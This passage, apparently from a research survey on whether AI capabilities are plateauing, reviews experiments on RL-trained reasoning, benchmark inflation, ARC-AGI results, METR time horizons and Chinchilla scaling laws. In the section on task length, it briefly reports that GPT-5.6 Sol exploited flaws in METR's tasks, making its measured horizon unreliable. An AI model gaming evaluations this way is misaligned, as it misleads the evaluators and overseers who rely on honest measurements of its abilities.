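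They tested this by training a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen and colleagues also tried updating the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. These updates could only discourage wrong answers, since there were no correct ones to reinforce, yet the model became able to solve new problems and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

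### Longer training

Another reply was that the RL runs had been too short. In *ProRL* (May 2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on logic puzzles, mathematics, programming and science, with several measures to keep its answers varied. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model could not, however many times it tried.

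Four of ProRL's researchers then helped to test the claim with far more attempts. For Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, a question counts as within a model's reach if at least one attempt passes the check, with up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 16,384 on some puzzles. They compared six RL-trained models with their starting points:

| Trained model (weights) | Solved before and after RL | Only after | Only before | Neither |
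|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5 billion) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

All six lost more questions than they gained. Some of the changes in both directions must be luck, since a question that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts can easily enter or drop out of the count. But luck would not make losses exceed gains every time.

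Results on individual puzzles support both sides of the dispute. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time on its first attempt and the starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% and the starting model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tried. ProRL's claim that RL can enable a model to solve new problems therefore holds, but such gains are a small part of RL's effect on these models.

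Longer training also seems unlikely to explain the difference. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that RL narrows a model's abilities at first and expands them if training continues. Wu and colleagues saw nearly the opposite on two benchmarks, where the model could solve more questions partway through training but fewer at the end than at the start. Chen and colleagues also found gains early in training and losses late.

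A model that uses tools might gain more from RL. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to search for the director's name and then use the result in a second search. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 200 search questions, then gave the original and trained models 64 attempts each at 100 new two-step questions like this. The original model solved 77 at least once. The trained model solved 81, including five that the original had missed, but missed one that the original had solved. They conclude that RL "genuinely enlarges" what the agent can do, but if RL made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur by chance about one time in five.

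Their comparison with imitation is more convincing. A third model, trained on expert solutions to the same 200 questions, solved only 73. The RL model solved nine questions that the imitation model could not, and failed on one that the imitation model solved. But when Wu and colleagues used about 100,000 mathematics problems, imitation preserved more of the model's range than RL did.

### Building new skills from old ones

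Experiments with standard benchmarks cannot show whether a skill is new, because nobody knows everything the base model has seen. Researchers can test this more cleanly by teaching a model the parts of a skill and withholding the combination. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model several functions that transform strings of letters, then used RL on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned combinations it had not seen, including longer chains than any in its RL training. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the individual steps. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

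RL on single functions was not enough either; the training problems had to require combining functions. Yuan and colleagues argue that base models catch up with RL-trained models at large k only on tasks the base models already do fairly well, and that these are the tasks critics had examined.

Their model had still been trained on a great deal of text before the experiment, and might have learned to combine steps from that text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, removed that possibility by training a small transformer from scratch in an artificial language with 20 symbols. Each rule of the language replaces a short string with a single symbol, or the reverse. In pretraining, the model saw only one rule applied at a time. During RL, it had to reduce long strings to a target symbol, and was rewarded only if its work was correctly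 formatted and ended with that symbol.

The model could write at most 256 tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more tokens than that, so the model needed a shortcut. Suppose the rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*. A model that knows only the rules reduces *bae* to *bc* and then to *a*. After enough RL, the model went directly from *bae* to *a*. Nobody had shown it such a step. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check which of its shortcuts were valid.

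The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts per problem, while the RL-trained model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Early in RL training, the model mostly got better at applying single rules. Valid shortcuts became common later, and by the end most of those it used were ones it had discovered earlier in training.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried retraining the model on its own successful attempts. Its performance improved faster at first but then levelled off, because the model copied any invalid steps in those attempts. RL also uses failed attempts at the same problem, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

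The same thing happened in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty with 40 circuits each, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the version before RL rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The RL-trained model also applied one simplification correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never demonstrated or required it. These shortcuts are small abstractions that the model formed and reused, which is evidence against the strongest version of Javed's complaint, that current systems cannot form any. But they are very modest. Each does in one step what the model could already do in several, and the problems were impossible without them only because of the limit on length.

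Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found out when this kind of learning fails. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved a problem that mixed them, in 64 attempts at each of 150 problems. Qu then gave some versions 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed problems before applying the same RL to all of them. The table gives the single-attempt success rate before and after RL:

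| Model | No mixed examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

Gemma's rise from zero fits the same pattern. Qu checked its training problems and found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave RL enough successes to start from. The other two models knew every step but had no successes for RL to reinforce.

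Qu argues that the two camps describe different situations. When a base model already solves most problems occasionally, RL mainly makes it reliable, as Yue and colleagues found. RL can build a skill that was not usable before if the model knows the steps but only rarely reaches a full solution. If it never reaches one, RL alone does nothing. Qu's account fits the experiments better than either camp's general claim, although Qu tested it only on toy problems.

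On long tasks, greater reliability is also hard to distinguish from new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises per-step accuracy to 98% without teaching the model any new kind of step, the model succeeds on 36% of attempts.

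Results in mathematics suggest that models can learn to combine skills outside invented languages too. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains existing problems so that each one requires the answer to the one before. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to handle more numbers than it had trained on and unseen arrangements of operations, but it stayed weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as 50 − (20 − (8 ÷ 2)).

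RL has helped less with harder kinds of novelty. In *OMEGA* (2025), it raised a model's accuracy on problems about rotating polygons by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%. But accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when problems required a different strategy from the one the model had practised. On problems about the rank of a matrix, where the base model had done unusually well, RL made it worse.

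The models in these RL experiments have between tens of millions and 32 billion weights, and most are much smaller than the leading systems. Their successes are better evidence about large models than their failures are. If RL can produce a reusable shortcut in a tiny network, there is little reason to expect that it couldn't do so in a larger one. A small model may fail only because it never reached a first success, and a stronger model will reach more first successes.

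### Orbits and modular addition

Other experiments test whether a model trained only to predict learns the rule that generates its data. The clearest positive example is *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 112, so 80 + 50 gives 17. The training data contained 30% of the possible sums. The network first memorised these and failed on the rest, but after much more training it began to get the unseen sums right.

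By examining the weights, they worked out how. The network represents each number as an angle, using the sine and cosine of several multiples of it. It then combines two numbers with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which amounts to adding the angles, and chooses the answer whose angle matches the total. Angles wrap around just as the numbers do. Nobody had given the network any trigonometry. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favoured this compact method over a memorised table, much as Gwern had suggested for ordinary addition. The mathematics was not new to people, and every example followed one exact rule, but the network did find a general method that its training data never stated.

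A larger model did not manage this with planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran the orbit experiment that Posner and colleagues cite in arguing that prediction is not explanation. They simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

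Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need little extra training to predict the force on each planet. They gave their model some extra training on this task, then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses. For other samples it found different formulas that made no more sense. The program did find Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

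The test was somewhat unfair. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, and a light planet follows almost the same path around its sun whatever its mass, so the positions contain very little information about the planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the law. But a model that had learned the law should still have shown the force falling with the square of the distance. Transformers trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when the researchers fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places. These incorrect boards still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones, so the models had kept only the information they needed to predict moves.

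In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with planets to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without indicating which bins were next to each other, so the model had to learn the layout of space from scratch, and it did so badly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that the model learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions the model received. To find out what it was computing, they tested how accurately a linear formula could predict various quantities from its internal activations, with 1 as a perfect score.

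A model given 100 past positions learned something like Kepler's description of orbits. It represented the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly, with a score of about 0.998, and the gravitational force less well, at about 0.9. A model given only two positions learned something more like Newton's description, representing the force almost exactly, at about 0.999, and the orbit's dimensions less well.

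This refutes the idea that a transformer trained to predict cannot learn a physical law. However, the researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two, and they looked for the force because they knew it was there. Giving the model more positions also improved its predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured the ellipses.

### Models trained on old text

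A more ambitious test would carry out Genewein and colleagues' thought experiment by training a model only on old science. A model trained on text that ends in 1913, for example, could not have learned about general relativity from that text, because Einstein completed the theory in 1915. Several groups have trained models on historical text, but so far these models are better suited to studying the style and knowledge of a period than to testing whether a model can make discoveries.

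One problem is that these models are small. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, which has 774 million weights and was trained on 26.5 billion tokens of books published between 1880 and 1914. Today's leading models train on trillions of tokens. GPT-1914 imitates the prose of its period well, but its continuations make less sense than a modern model's. Talkie-1930 is much larger, with 13 billion weights, but its instruction-tuned version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a model this weak failed to discover relativity, that would be almost no evidence about what models can learn from prediction.

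The other problem is leakage, since a modern account of an old event can easily end up among the old books. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for this by asking models about 2,344 historical events. A model that correctly answers questions about events after its cutoff must have been trained on later text. The check works only if the model can also answer questions about events before the cutoff, because a model that gets every answer wrong will look free of leaks.

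Other researchers have tried to test the same thing in modern models by hiding details the models might remember. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-weight model pairs of theories and asked which one reinterprets the evidence. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, which share much of their mathematics. Across 60 trials covering three historical episodes and two invented ones, the model chose correctly 87% of the time when it could see the real names. When the researchers replaced the names, it was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. Relativity was the exception. The model chose correctly in every relativity trial, even without the real names, because it could still recognise the formula.

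That is good evidence that this model was remembering the history of science rather than judging the theories. But this was a small test of one fairly small model, and no group of physicists attempted the renamed version, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the renaming.

*InquiTree* (2026) instead turns 30 scientific papers into research problems for AI agents and compares the agents' scores on papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. The agents did worse on the later papers, and *InquiTree* concludes that they cannot yet drive scientific discovery by themselves. The gap suggests that scores on older papers partly reflect memory. But it does not support such a broad conclusion, because AI systems have settled long-open problems in mathematics whose solutions could not have been in their training data.

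### Judging research ideas

The experiments so far have answers that a computer or a historian can check. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) studied research ideas, which are harder to check. They recruited 49 natural language processing researchers to write one proposal each, and had a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style to hide who had written them, and 79 experts reviewed them blind.

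The reviewers rated the machine's ideas as more novel than the human ideas (an average of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8) and perhaps slightly less feasible. The system generated 4,000 short ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were not near-duplicates of others. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since most researchers came up with an idea for the study instead of using one they had been saving.

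In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned each of 43 experts a human or machine idea to carry out. The experts each spent more than 100 hours on their projects and wrote short papers about the results, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The machine's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on many measures.

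Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and in these trials it wrote proposals without being able to test them. A current agent can run a first experiment and drop an idea that fails, so the trials are a poor measure of how good today's systems' ideas are. They do show that expert reviewers can overrate a proposal that reads well, which could also happen with a newer model's proposals. Blind ratings of AI-written proposals are therefore weak evidence of insight until someone has carried out the proposed research.

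## Benchmark results and whether they carry over to unfamiliar tasks

Outsiders know the leading models mainly through their benchmark scores, which have risen quickly. The first premise of the plateau argument depends on whether the scores rose because the models became more capable in general or because developers fitted them to the tests.

### How scores become inflated

Contamination is the simplest way to get a misleading score. Most benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers end up on web pages that become part of the pretraining corpus. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can remove exact copies of test questions from the training text, but paraphrases, translations and forum discussions are harder to find.

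A model can also be fitted to a test it has never seen. Developers choose the tasks used in RL, so a developer who wants a higher score on a programming benchmark can build thousands of similar tasks and train the model on them. The model learns a skill this way, but the skill may be narrower than the benchmark's name suggests.

Picking the version of a model with the best score inflates that score, even without further training. Suppose a developer tests ten versions on 100 questions, and each would answer 70% of an endless supply of questions correctly. Luck typically moves each score by four or five points. If the luck is independent, the best of the ten will average about 77% on these questions and 70% on new ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tried 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4.

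In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, said he was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes the bug but introduces a second one, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

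Sutskever offered two explanations. RL might make models too narrowly focused, or the people who design RL tasks might be taking their inspiration from the benchmarks, in effect training models for the tests. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, and one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thought current models were an extreme version of the first. His underlying claim was that models generalise far worse than people do. His company is betting on a different approach, so he has an interest in that diagnosis. He did not predict a lasting stall, and expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

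### Old tests with new questions

If models score well because they have been fitted to a test, their scores should collapse on new questions of the same kind. In 2019, Recht and colleagues checked this by collecting new photographs for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, using the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old scores had been too high. But the models that had done better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, with a slightly larger lead, so a decade of competition on ImageNet had produced real improvements.

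Language models have a worse contamination problem because they train on so much of the internet. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new questions to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some model families were up to 8% less accurate on the new questions than on the originals, and the drop tended to be larger for models that could more easily reproduce the original questions. The leading models of the time did almost as well on the new questions as on the originals.

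Larger changes to the questions lowered scores more. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) edited competition problems so that the usual method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. The edited problems were also harder in themselves, so only part of the loss comes from models misapplying a memorised method.

Annual competitions provide new problems for testing models. In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues tested leading models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release, and almost all scored below 5% on written proofs. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the low scores in March were a poor guide to performance even four months later.

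### ARC-AGI

Rewritten questions still resemble the originals. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and he designed ARC-AGI so that every puzzle would be different. In the first two versions, a puzzle consists of a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. One pair might show a blue ring on the left and the same ring with a yellow centre on the right. The solver works out the rule from the pairs and applies it to a new grid, and must get every square right. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Memorised answers should be useless because each puzzle has its own rule and the official test puzzles are not public.

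ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has verified the scores in the table below. Costs are per puzzle for the first two versions, but cover the whole test set for the third.

| Version | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% | |
| | o3 preview, December 2024 | 88% | about $4,500 |
| | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 54% | $15.72 |
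| | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 85% | $13.62 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| | GPT-6 Astra, own notes only | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved | 99.9% | $18,817 |

For about five years, larger and larger base models failed to solve the first version of the test, and then a model trained with RL to reason at length succeeded. This supports Chollet's view that pretraining alone was not enough, but it is also evidence against the prediction that deep learning would never solve such puzzles. However, a fairly good score on the test did not require much intelligence, since programs that mostly searched by brute force had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles in a 2020 contest.

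ARC's designers built the second version to resist brute force, and checked that every puzzle had been solved by at least two people. The scores should still be discounted somewhat. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct ARC numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. Its training data evidently included ARC material. Training on the format can teach a model which kinds of rule to try, even though it cannot supply the rule of an unseen puzzle.

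ARC-AGI-3 changed the format to simple turn-based games without instructions, so the solver has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on whether the solver finishes and how few actions it needs. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, reviewers read 160 attempts by the two models, which had scored below 0.5%. The models sometimes dropped a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one, and a common failure was to see what a single action did but misunderstand the game as a whole.

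GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, nearly solved the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The lower score is the better comparison with other companies' models, because everyone uses that same interface. Much of the shortfall in that score came from limited memory, so a low score can understate a model's ability.

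ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing less exploration than AI systems. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the human baseline. With its reasoning preserved and on its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It also invented a compact notation for each game, recording objects, rules and planned moves in a kind of algebra. Astra thus formed new abstractions and planned with them on a small scale, which Javed had said current systems cannot do.

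Humans and Astra still differ in cost. Human testers earned roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses, while a complete run of Astra cost many thousands of dollars. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built system, Tycho, that reached 100% in July 2026 for $2,986, but it did so on the public demonstration games, which its builders could see while designing it.

None of the three versions tests everything that "insight" covers. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not describe Astra as having general intelligence. But the test was built to expose systems that do well only on what they have practised, so it is now hard to argue that the leading models' high scores reflect only memorised skill.

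### Scores that rise together

Models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated, which we would not expect if training on tests taught only those tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, collected the scores of dozens of public models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. They found that a single weighted combination of these scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Psychologists find a similar common factor in human test scores.

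The correlation across tests may arise because larger models trained on more data tend to be better at everything, which would be a kind of general ability. But a developer could produce the same pattern by fitting its models to every popular test. The common factor is therefore stronger evidence of general ability when it extends to tests released after the models.

A capability index turns this pattern into a measuring scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues (2025) at the research group Epoch AI describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gives each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope *a*. The predicted score is

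score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(C − D))).

A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score rises from there. The index can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests, so it can cover both early models, which fail every hard test, and recent ones, which get full marks on the easy ones.

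The index's units are arbitrary, so a gain of ten points has no meaning by itself. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as the downside of combining many benchmarks into one number. Flaws in the benchmarks also carry over to the index. If developers have fitted their models to most of those benchmarks, the index will be too high as well.

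### Why flat scores near the maximum are not a plateau

The same formula shows what happens to the score of a model that keeps improving at a constant rate. With a slope of 1, each additional unit of capability has the following effect:

| Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
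| 4 | 98% | 3 points |
| 5 | 99% | 1 point |

Capability rises as much in the last row as in the second, but by then the curve of scores is almost flat. Mistakes in the answer key make the curve flatten sooner. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks. They treated a benchmark as more saturated when the gap between its best and fifth-best scores was small relative to the expected error. By this measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, as were 55% of those more than five years old, although a difference that small could be chance.

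The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. On a test with 10,000 questions, scores of 92% and 90% are clearly different, but their method treats the test as having 100 questions and classes it as highly saturated. When they used the actual number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although their order from least to most saturated hardly changed.

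A study of 60 benchmarks found that those with private questions saturated about as much as those with public ones. If that holds up, leaked questions are not the main reason benchmarks saturate. But only four of the 60 had private questions, which is too few to tell.

Their distinction between saturation and stagnation is more useful for the plateau argument. A benchmark stagnates when the top models have similar scores, well below the maximum. This could mean that every developer has hit the same obstacle, as would happen in a real plateau, or that the test is broken. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing had checks that rejected correct solutions. Stagnation can also end abruptly, as it did on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3.

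### The length of tasks that models complete

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it, which avoids the fixed maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which the model is predicted to succeed in 50% of attempts. The time the model itself spends working is a different quantity and is usually much shorter.

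To calculate it, METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In the original version the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are fitted separately for each model. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, about 2 hours 17 minutes. A horizon is not a promise about any one task. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

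In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon, the length of tasks AI models can finish as measured by how long they take a person, doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time has since become shorter. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used a new suite of longer and more open-ended tasks. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Growth on this measure shows no slowdown that would suggest a plateau.

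The human times are the weakest part of the method. In the earlier suite of 228 tasks, 29% had no valid measured time, so METR relied on expert estimates. It had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Most human times in the new suite are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the earlier analysis with this uncertainty included. If the human times were consistently too high or too low, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The work-week figure is therefore much less certain than the trend.

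Another problem is that the time a task takes people does not always reflect how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a nonlinear relationship between the two and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A model could move from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks with little improvement, so some of the earlier growth was easier than it looked. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with time. Recent models are well past that point, which makes their gains harder to dismiss.

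Cheating has also begun to distort the measurements. In June 2026, METR could not give a reliable horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model exploited flaws in the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon at about 11 hours if METR counts the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

### Work that no program can score

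Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks come with full instructions and a definite test of success. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked the result. The November 2026 suite therefore included a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered good enough to use. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

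These results fit the theory that training works best where a computer can check the answer. They also show improvement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to establish a rate of progress.

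Records of everyday use offer a larger sample. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own employees gave to AI. The length of task that a model completes 80% of the time was about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data and 9 minutes in Google's. Estimates derived from METR's measure were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

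The 80% threshold exaggerates the difference, because some of the work that employees assign is badly specified or impossible. If a fifth of it is, even a perfect worker would have no 80% horizon. But some of the difference is real. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on the tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

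## Measurements of returns to scale

A model's benchmark score depends on its size, its training data, its developers' methods and how much they trained it on tasks similar to the benchmark. To measure what scale alone adds, researchers train many models by one method, vary only the model size and the amount of data, and record the pretraining loss. The losses follow a simple formula that shows diminishing returns to scale.

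### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a scaling law to the results. It takes its name from Chinchilla, a model they built to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss per token, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because a text can continue in several ways and nobody can know which one the writer chose. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

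With these values, multiplying both the weights and the tokens by ten has the following effect:

| Weights | Tokens | Loss due to size | Loss due to data | Total loss | Fall from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 | 0.45 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.80 | 0.11 |

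Using ten times as many weights divides the size term by about 2.2, and using ten times as many tokens divides the data term by about 1.9. Each step therefore removes about half of the remaining avoidable loss, so each fall in loss is about half the previous one. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so each row needs a hundred times as much compute as the row above. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss.

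Increasing only model size or only training data works less well than increasing both. By the formula, a model with a billion weights would never reach a loss below 2.04, however much text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been making their models too big for their data. Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many weights and only 300 billion training tokens.

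The constants are less certain than they look. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the same experiments in 2024, they estimated E at about 1.82, which is higher than the total loss in the last row of the table. The constants also describe only one training method and one kind of text. A better method changes them and can let a developer reach a lower loss with the same compute. The formula predicts diminishing returns from using the same method and kind of text at a larger scale.

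### Why loss doesn't measure ability

A small difference in loss can make a large difference in the probability a model gives to a passage. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. These probabilities multiply, so over 100 tokens the model with the lower loss gives the actual text about three million times the probability that the other does.

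The average loss also doesn't show which tokens the model has got better at predicting. Much of any text is spelling, grammar and stock phrases, which small models already predict well. Later improvements must therefore come increasingly from the parts that small models predict poorly, such as the next step of an argument. Gwern concluded from this that the last small reductions in loss may matter most. If so, ability could grow steadily while the loss falls ever more slowly.

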